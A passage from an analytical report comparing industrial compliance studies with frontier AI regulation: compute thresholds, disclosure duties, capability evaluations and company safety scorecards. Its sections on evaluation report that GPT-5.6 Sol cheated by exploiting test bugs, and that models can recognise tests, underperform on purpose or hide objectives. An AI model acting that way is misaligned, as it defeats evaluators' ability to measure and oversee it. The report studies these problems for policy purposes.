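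The gap largely closed soon after IIHS began to rate it. The first passenger-side ratings came in 2017, according to IIHS's *About our tests*, and in October of that year 10 of the first 13 midsize cars rated good, according to Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017). The research tests of the year before had warned the industry. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) quotes Mueller, who thought the new passenger airbags in many of these cars looked designed for her test and for a similar one the government was considering. In a later round of tests, five of seven small SUVs rated good, compared with one in the 2016 group, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

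Building vehicles to do well in a crash test did save lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports an analysis of crashes from 2012 to 2020, in which drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The federal data don't identify small overlap crashes, so the figure covers all frontal crashes, and the benefit in the kind the test imitates is probably larger. Drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles had an 11% lower risk, so the analysis detected little added benefit from improving a rating from acceptable to good. IIHS was evaluating its own programme, though it adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver age and sex. By 2023, nearly every new vehicle it tested was rated good on both sides.

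Carmakers have continued to score badly on new crash tests. When IIHS began to score protection for back-seat passengers, two of 15 compact crossovers rated good, as TFLcar's *IIHS Updates Front Overlap Crash Test to Measure Rear Passenger Injuries* reported. In January 2026, according to IIHS's *News releases*, only four of the first 18 small SUVs did well in a new evaluation of neck injuries. These low first scores suggest that carmakers rarely get far ahead of the tests, but they don't prove neglect, because IIHS picks its tests by looking for crashes that still hurt people, and cars are likely to do badly in those. IIHS has retired its roof-strength test and the first versions of its side and moderate overlap tests as the ratings stopped distinguishing between cars or better versions arrived. If it hadn't kept updating its tests, improvements would probably have stopped at protecting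 the driver.

### Paper mills that stayed far below their permits

American pulp and paper mills also have to keep their pollution under a limit set by a regulator, but their record is almost the reverse of that of Gujarat's factories. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, followed 251 large mills in 28 states for 14 years between 1990 and 2004. They studied two of the main pollutants that mills discharge into rivers, organic waste (which regulators measure by the oxygen it uses as it decays) and suspended solids. The average mill discharged 38% of its permitted organic waste and 31% of its permitted solids. In a typical month, about 1% of mills broke a limit.

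Mills report these figures themselves, and the Gujarat findings are a reason to doubt such figures. But American employees who falsify a report risk prison, and a review by the federal Environmental Protection Agency had confirmed that the database was accurate. Shimshack and Ward also found no evidence that mills reported different discharges when an inspector was taking samples.

State regulators issued only 39 fines for these pollutants in the whole period, and half of them were for $9,000 or less. Yet in the year after a state fined one mill, discharges across that state fell by about 7%. The drop appeared at all levels of discharge, so violators were not the only mills that responded. A quarter of monthly readings for organic waste were below 17% of the permitted level, and even at that level discharges fell after a fine, though by less than at the dirtier mills.

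Even a mill that normally uses a third of its allowance can break its limit, because its discharges vary a great deal. Bacteria break down the organic waste, often in open-air basins, and they work less well when the temperature or acidity changes. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that normally discharged less than half their limit, and 123 of the 251 mills broke a limit at least once in the 14 years. Mills at greater risk of an accidental violation cut their organic waste by more after a fine. Their cuts in solids didn't depend on their risk of breaking the solids limit, and were probably a by-product of the cuts in organic waste, because the same treatment removes both.

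This is the safety margin from the cost model. Shimshack and Ward conclude that changes in over-compliance come from ordinary economic incentives, not altruism, but they say they don't try to explain why average discharges stayed so low. States don't impose fines at random. A state that starts to fine mills may be getting tougher in several ways at once, and the 7% probably reflects the mills' impression of all of them. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the fines among the mills, the effect disappeared, so a nationwide trend is an unlikely cause.

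Case studies do more to explain the low average. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, start from an older view in which a law-abiding company considered its duties to society met once it had met its legal ones. Some companies obeyed the law only to avoid penalties. Others took the regulations as a measure of what society expected of them, and so relied on their permits to decide how much care was enough. The second attitude is what we would expect to find inside companies if crowding out were happening.

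The three researchers' wider project combined interviews with emissions data from 14 pulp and paper mills in Georgia, Washington State, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. Most mills had gone beyond their legal duties in several ways. Tighter regulation and political pressure over three decades explained why all the mills had improved so much, but not why some remained ahead of others. Those differences depended more on the outlook of a mill's managers and on pressure from neighbours and environmental groups, which the researchers call the mill's social licence.

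Fourteen mills are too few to separate these influences precisely, and managers who explain their company's good record to an interviewer may overstate how good their motives were. Still, the two studies are compatible. Fear of an accidental violation can explain year-to-year changes in a mill's performance, while its neighbours and managers explain lasting differences between mills. These companies had worked under permits for decades and still cared what the town thought of them, so the legal limit had not displaced that concern, at least not entirely. The concern probably lasted in part because neighbours can smell a pulp mill.

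### Laws that require a plan

Management-based regulation is the closest industrial counterpart to the laws on frontier AI. American regulators use it for food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention. A food processor, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter its production line and control them.

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, thinks management-based regulation may be the best strategy where a regulator can't easily measure performance, or can't safely wait to measure it afterwards, as with a catastrophe. It also suits industries whose firms differ so much that no single technology would work for all of them. But its requirements are vague, because an inspector has to judge whether a plan amounts to good management, and people disagree about what good management is. A firm aiming for the legal minimum would find it hard to identify that minimum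 exactly, although it could guess that a well-presented plan would do much to satisfy an inspector.

During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared roughly 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than the others. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to produce less waste.

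On average, these plants did more than file the required plan. One plausible reason is that factories pay for the chemicals they waste, so managers who had to study their waste found savings they had missed. If so, the extra effort was not costly in the terms of the cost model, and the first condition for floor-targeting failed. The benefit would then shrink once a factory had made the easy savings, and it would be a poor guide to precautions that never pay for themselves.

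*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, reaches a similar result with a different method. It estimates the effect of pollution-prevention measures on factories' toxic releases, using a 1990 federal act and differences in when states adopted their own programmes. The effects were substantial enough to be strong evidence that such measures can change pollution. However, the paper warns that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

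That warning applies to both studies, because their data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories report their own releases. A factory might lower its reported figure by estimating its releases more favourably. The state planning laws produced only plans, and researchers could tell whether those laws worked only because a separate federal law produced a figure in pounds for each factory and year.

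The wider literature is cautious. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* argues that these strategies deserve more attention because they can work. But Coglianese and Nash, who wrote it, expect the results to be too small or too unreliable for plans to become society's main protection against pollution. Coglianese and Nash (2006) also note that there were few empirical studies and that little effort had gone into combining them. The industrial evidence on the form of law that most resembles the rules on frontier AI is therefore fairly encouraging but rather thin.

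### Violations in the post

Other laws work by publicizing violations. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give their customers a yearly report listing any violations of the legal limits for drinking water. In a 2008 article, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that this requirement cut the larger utilities' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

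Households can rarely change their water supplier, so fear of losing customers is unlikely to be the cause. Embarrassment is a more likely one, as are complaints to the local officials who often run the utility or appoint the people who do. It must also have helped that the report came to the customer's home and listed occasions when the utility had broken a limit set by someone else. A report in which a company describes its own methods gives readers much less to complain about.

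The tap-water result also differs from the usual picture of firms aiming at the legal minimum. The limits on contaminants stayed in force throughout, but utilities had been breaking them, and publicity led more utilities to comply. A count of violations can't show whether publicity also led any utility to cut contaminants further than the law required.

### Symbolic compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but did not set out in detail what they had to do. In a 1992 article, the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they had responded. They had mainly created equal-opportunity offices and written rules against discrimination.

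She argues that employers do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedure more than results, and is weakly enforced. An office or a written policy is a visible sign that the employer is trying to comply. Other employers copy it, and it eventually becomes what compliance means, whether or not the organisation hires and promotes people any differently. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Unlike the false readings in Gujarat, it doesn't require anyone to lie, because the office and the policy exist and managers may sincerely believe that they have done what the law requires.

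Edelman's survey recorded when organisations created such procedures, so it is better evidence that they spread than that they were only for show. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study of the procedures' effects, using records of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. The share of women and Black people in management tended to rise after an employer made particular people responsible for diversity, through a committee or a staff post. Diversity training had little effect. The same body of law therefore led to both useful procedures and nearly useless ones, and much depended on whether anyone had to answer for the outcome.

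In later work, Edelman argued that American judges gradually came to accept these offices and policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. If she is right, employers helped define the legal minimum, which moved towards what they were already doing. Something similar could happen wherever regulated companies write the criteria others use to judge them, as frontier developers do under SB 53 and the Code of Practice.

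### Which conditions decided the results

None of these studies found a careful firm cutting back to a new legal minimum, but most of them could not have detected it. The Gujarat and paper mill studies began long after the limits took effect, and the crash tests have no earlier data for the passenger's side. The studies of planning laws and tap-water reports did track performance as the rules came in. It improved on average, though a few of the best performers could still have cut back.

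The table gives the condition on which each result seems to have turned. For the planning laws that condition is partly a guess.

| Study | Type of rule | Direction of the result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Numerical pollution limit, with private audits | Reports bunched under the limit, while most plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles | Plants chose and paid the auditors, and nobody repeated the measurements |
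| IIHS, small overlap test | Private crash rating, with no legal force | Four of seven models clearly weaker on the untested side | The test covered one side, and no other organisation ran it |
| Shimshack and Ward, paper mills | Numerical discharge permit | Over-compliance, which grew after fines | Discharges varied by accident, and mills took the threat of fines seriously |
| Gunningham and colleagues, paper mills | Permits in five jurisdictions | Most mills did more than the law required | Pressure from neighbours and activists, and the managers' outlook |
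| Bennear, planning laws | Management-based regulation | Larger falls in toxic releases | Probably that planning uncovered savings; a separate register made the effect measurable |
| Bennear and Olmstead, tap water | Compulsory disclosure of violations | Fewer violations at larger utilities | Each customer received a report of broken limits that the utility had not set |
| Edelman, employers | Ambiguous ban on discrimination | Offices and policies spread, with uncertain effects on practice | The law was vague and procedural, and enforcement was weak |
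| Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, employers | The same ban, with procedures of the employer's choosing | Some procedures improved diversity in management, and others did little | Whether particular people were responsible for the result |

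## Whether AI capability and safety can be measured well enough to aim at

Two of the six conditions for floor-targeting, a clear line and precise control, depend on measurement. The rules for frontier AI contain three kinds of line:

- Numerical triggers, which are the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds for training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) and the $500 million threshold for revenue.
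- Procedural duties to write, publish or report something.
- Capability thresholds, which each company writes in its own safety framework and then judges for itself.

### Staying under a number

Training compute would be easy to aim at. A company has to reserve its chips well before a large training run, and total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each do 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in about 19 days. Each day adds about 5% of that total, so a company could stay just under the threshold by stopping a day early.

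Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended training compute as a measure partly because a company can work it out early and outsiders can in principle check it. It also tends to rise with a model's abilities. They recommended it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny.

EU rules allow some imprecision in counting compute. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a company must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and it can estimate its compute from its hardware or the model's design if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be within that margin even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10^25. A company that feared its estimate was 30% too low would have to stop at an estimated 7 × 10^24 to be sure of staying under the threshold.

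Staying under the compute threshold doesn't guarantee lighter duties, because the Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk based on their number of users, scalability or access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It can do this even if the company never notified it of the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. A company above the threshold can submit evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. In practice, the threshold mostly affects whether the Commission or the company has to make the case about a model's risk.

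The revenue trigger matters less. The largest developers are so far above $500 million that they couldn't get under it without giving up most of their business, and California's law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A smaller developer might anticipate crossing the threshold, but it would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid extra reporting.

### Looking for models just under the line

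If companies were avoiding the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, there should be many models just below it and few just above. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 or more, and six of them, including Inflection-2 and Mistral Large, are just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. But the list goes only to about the middle of 2025, before the EU duties took effect, so it can't show how companies have responded to them.

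Epoch also mentions models just under the compute threshold, such as Meta's Llama-3 70B. Meta was clearly not avoiding the threshold, since in the same year it trained Llama 3.1-405B with nearly four times that much compute.

Outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to reveal bunching. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With that much error, a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Ito and Sallee could find the clusters of Japanese cars because they knew each car's weight to within 10 kg, less than 1% of the total.

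Some models have even moved from one side of 10^26 to the other. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but the CSIS count of May 2026, which also relied on Epoch's estimates, puts it above 10^26. The list has Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, labeled speculative, but CSIS did not include it among the three models it counted.

The companies know their true compute figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime gave regulators a technical means of verifying that reported compute was accurate or that a company had disclosed every relevant run. Heim and Koessler's point that outsiders could check the figure is therefore true only in principle so far.

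The leading companies have a strong commercial reason to exceed these compute thresholds. xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025), the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations, used 46 times the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. A Japanese carmaker got an easier target by adding about a tenth to a car's weight, but a leading AI company would have to train a model on a small fraction of its rivals' compute to avoid the EU's heavier duties.

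Smaller firms that adapt someone else's model have more reason to stay under a compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A blog post by HumanXAI (2026) openly advises such firms to set a hard limit on compute below the regulatory threshold before they start, but it is a single post, it overstates the maximum fine, and it doesn't show that any firm has followed the advice.

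A company can also make a model more capable without using more training compute, for example by letting it use more compute when it answers a question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could use such methods to avoid the heavier duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to this later use of compute. But companies use these methods mainly because they improve the product, so a capable model below the training compute threshold would be weak evidence of avoidance unless the company's planning documents mentioned the threshold.

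### Duties that a document can satisfy

Procedural duties are the easiest legal minimums to meet exactly, because a company can see whether it has published a document by the deadline. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one EU duty is to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train a model. "Sufficiently detailed" is open to interpretation, but a company can copy the length and layout of documents that the regulator has already accepted.

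*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), separates legal sufficiency from verification. A company may satisfy the letter of a statute with its own attestation or an internal review, while an independent expert still can't check the underlying claim. The paper compares the access that each set of rules seems to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. It rates the gap for the EU's Article 55 as partly closable with better access. SB 53 gets the worst rating because it kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but replaced outside safety determinations with disclosure.

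The ratings are Seth and Sankarapu's own judgements, and the statutes don't promise the level of proof they look for. But the ratings show why publishing is an easy line to aim at. Two companies can publish equally complete documents that don't let a reader tell which company's model is safer.

### Three readings of one model

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as give a novice real help in making a biological weapon or automate AI research. To find out whether a model has reached it, the company has to turn that description into tests and then decide what the results mean.

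METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

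The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. The result changed enormously depending on whether METR counted these attempts as failures, counted them as successes, or left them out.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
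|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

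METR had estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was less than five times the bottom, while the top of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol was eight times the bottom even under METR's usual rule.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on evidence from the model's own developer.

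### Why the tests lose precision

Part of the trouble is that models outgrow their tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ *B*

*B* is the validity of the test. A question adds more to *B* the closer its difficulty is to the ability of the best models. It adds almost nothing if every model can answer it or if it has leaked into the training data. If a test has 100 equally important questions and the best models now find 80 of them easy, *B* falls to a fifth of its old value and the noise becomes five times as large. New questions have to be harder than the old ones, so they cost more to write. Esposito and Zhang expect private test-makers to produce too few, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

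When a model completes every task in a test, the result may still show whether it has crossed a capability threshold. If the threshold is no harder than the hardest task, the model has crossed it. But if the threshold is far harder, the company can't tell from a perfect score whether the model has crossed it. Full automation of AI research is far harder than METR's longest tasks, which take a person about a day.

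Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, and that experiments have produced models that underperform on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that hid the objective throughout the test would leave the same record as a model that never had one. They think ordinary tests are often good enough for narrower properties, such as bias or the presence of a stated ability.

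METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI caught and shared the incidents, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. But METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

### The chimney and the model

The emissions limits in the industrial studies are set in physical units that the factory didn't invent. An outsider can repeat a reading at the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but the Gujarat audits were badly wrong when nobody repeated the readings.

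Outsiders need an AI company's permission to repeat its tests. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without some of its restrictions, and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

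Even with full access, an outsider has a harder job than the engineer in Gujarat. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get about the same number, but two equally competent teams with the same GPT-5.6 Sol results could report 11 hours or 270, depending on a scoring rule that no law sets. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. AI developers can't yet give that kind of assurance.

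### Caution and leniency when the reading is poor

The earlier cost model assumed that an outside authority scored the firm. With a capability threshold, the company scores itself and has to decide what to do when the score is unclear. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that a new model has crossed the threshold. Stronger safeguards would cost *C*. If the company leaves them out and the model has crossed the threshold, it expects to lose *L* through accidents, lawsuits or exposure. The company is better off adding the safeguards when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

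With *C* at 1 and *L* at 10, a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold is enough for the company to treat it as dangerous, even without proof. Poor tests make this happen more often, because they rarely bring the chance below 10%. If *C* is 6 for the next level of safeguards, perhaps because the company would have to delay the release, it waits until the chance exceeds 60%. If outsiders would probably never find out that the model had crossed the threshold, *L* might be only 1.5, and the company would wait until the chance exceeded 67% even with *C* at 1.

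Several companies have acted as the first case predicts. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple AI companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold. In July, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology, the level below Critical.

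The companies' own statements are the main evidence of their motives here. The new safeguards mostly blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, so they probably cost little in sales, and announcing that a model might be dangerous also advertises its abilities. But the companies did act, and no binding rule required them to at the time. Their decisions look like the safety margin that a paper mill keeps to avoid accidental violations, except that the companies were applying their own limits rather than ones imposed from outside.

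Precaution of this kind may not be over-compliance. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to allow for errors in testing, so early classification may now be part of what they have agreed to do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* similarly interprets Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as the kind of staged access that the guidance on systemic risk suggests.

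A company also has a good deal of room to read an unclear result in its own favour. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. Under that standard, a rival's risky release can make a company's own model look more acceptable. Companies have also removed the numbers from some of their thresholds when revising them, which makes it harder to show that a model has crossed one.

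METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how a company could keep a model's measured ability below a threshold without lying. METR published three estimates of the model's ability and said it trusted none of them. The lowest, 11.3 hours, came from its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. A company could follow the same reasonable rule, publish 11.3 hours and never calculate the other two figures.

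This is evidence that companies have the opportunity to skew a reading in their own favor. A proven case of a company doing so would be much stronger evidence, but it would be hard to find because outsiders usually see only the company's conclusion. A company that classifies a model early has good reason to announce it, while one that gives itself the benefit of the doubt just releases the model, so the public record probably makes caution look more common than it is.

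## What changes when only a handful of companies are regulated

Even if every frontier developer could measure its models perfectly and published the results, there would be too few companies for a cluster at the legal minimum to stand out. Suppose twelve companies each have a one-in-six chance of landing near some line for reasons unrelated to the law. A researcher would expect to find two there, but luck alone would put five or more near the line about 4% of the time. With 1,200 plants and the same one-in-six chance, she would expect 200, and luck would seldom move that count by more than about 26 either way. If she found 500, the same share as five companies out of twelve, luck would not be a plausible explanation.

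The 4% figure assumes that two was the right number to expect. If the right number was three, five or more would turn up by chance about 16% of the time. The same error would raise the expected number of plants to 300, but chance would still almost never produce 500. A researcher who tested ten unrelated lines on the twelve companies would find a cluster this unlikely at one or more of them nearly a third of the time. Companies also copy one another, and if four of the five had adapted the fifth one's policy, the cluster would reflect a single decision.

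Twelve companies are far too few for the curve-fitting that economists use to measure bunching, so evidence about frontier AI companies has to come from documents and individual cases.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for SaferAI, provides the closest thing to a distribution of scores across companies. It covers the twelve AI companies that published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others had made the same promise but published nothing, so the scores leave out some of the weakest cases.

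The researchers based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it sets thresholds for them, what safeguards it applies, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it treats in an exemplary way. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two more checked them for consistency across companies, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

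Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Six of the twelve companies scored between 16% and 21%, but no score on this scale corresponds to a legal requirement. The scored version of Anthropic's framework dates from May 2025, four months before California's law was signed.

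A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company is widest in governance, where they score 75% and 20%. G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk, and Anthropic the only one with a clearly described executive in charge of it. Banks and nuclear operators have had such committees and officers for decades, so immature science is a poor excuse for AI companies that lack them. It is a better excuse for vague risk thresholds, where even the combined best practice scores only 39%.

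A company's score for its documents may not reflect what it does. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. Another company might take precautions that it never writes down. A company also earns credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The leaders may be able to learn from those companies, or those companies may find it easy to promise precautions that their weaker models will never need.

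### Report cards for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and each company's overall score is the average of its six grades on a scale up to 4.3. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

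The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December, and California's law took effect between that edition and this one. The table shows both editions alongside the SaferAI scores.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Index score, December 2025 | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
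| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No framework | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | 0.33 |

The three leaders' scores barely fell in the first five months of California's law, by 0.07 or less each. The lower-scoring companies didn't improve as a group. Meta improved, but xAI lost about half a point, even though, according to CSIS, the law covers it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lost about as much, but the law is unlikely to be the reason.

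Changes this small could also come from the grading. The new edition added two indicators, on companies' response to serious incidents and on military use of their models, and the panel gained a member. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so the score partly measures agreement with a policy position.

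Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest on both scorecards, but the scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks.

### Known by name

A textile mill in Gujarat that did the minimum was one of hundreds, and hardly anyone outside the Pollution Control Board would have known its name. Frontier developers are much more visible. When the new index came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported each leading company's grade and xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. In the cost model, that gives a company a reason to take care besides the legal penalty. An agency with so few companies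 to supervise can also learn how each one works, which makes it harder for a company to satisfy the agency with a well-presented document.

A closely watched company has a reason to disclose less. If one of five companies publishes a worrying test result, it alone gets the headlines, and readers may wrongly conclude that its models are the most dangerous. The legal risk of making firm promises is another reason to stay vague. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened the wording of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear explanation, though this was before any state could fine them for it.

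Having only a few companies in an industry can also protect each of them from punishment. If a pollution board closes one dye works, customers can turn to many others, but a regulator that barred one of the three or four leading AI models would disrupt a large share of the businesses and public offices that rely on it. A company that expects the regulator to hold back for that reason will fear a smaller penalty than the statute sets.

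### Care that depends on competitors

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so a dangerous ability that other models already offer may not count. Google DeepMind compares its models with those that are widely available. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

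The case for these clauses is that withholding an ability does little good when anyone can get it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. The objection is that if one company lowers its standard, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise.

A change to the cost model shows how this could happen. Suppose the value of each unit of care to a company is what it's worth for the company's own reasons, plus half of its rival's effort. The rival's effort matters because customers and staff compare the two companies, so a company loses less ground by taking time over safety when its rival does the same. If a careful company's own reasons are worth 0.75 and a careless company's are worth 0.2, they settle at efforts of 1.13 and 0.77. If the careless company loses its own reasons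 entirely, its effort falls to 0.5, and the careful company's effort falls to 1 even though its own reasons haven't changed.

Suppose instead that the careless company's motives don't change, but a law requires it to make an effort of at least 1. The careful company's effort rises from 1.13 to 1.25, even though it already met the legal minimum. So in a small industry, forcing the less careful company to do more can lead the more careful one to do more too. This works only if the law requires real care, because the careful company has no reason to respond if its rival can comply by filing a better document.

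In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version committed the company to unilaterally pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, although a clause about rivals already gave it a way to lower those requirements. Version 3 removed that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

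Rivalry is a likelier cause of the change than crowding out, even though the change came less than two months after California's law took effect. No state law requires a pause or offers a substitute for one, and the new condition refers to competitors, not regulators. OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards to competitors' behaviour when it revised its framework in April 2025, before any of the EU or state duties applied. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long published explanation of its own change with the unexplained revisions elsewhere. Still, a company that simply wanted to move faster could also blame its rivals.

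The index's grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The reviewers credited its detailed threat models and its provision for outside review. A company can therefore improve its framework as a document while withdrawing its most burdensome promise, and an average grade will not show the withdrawal.

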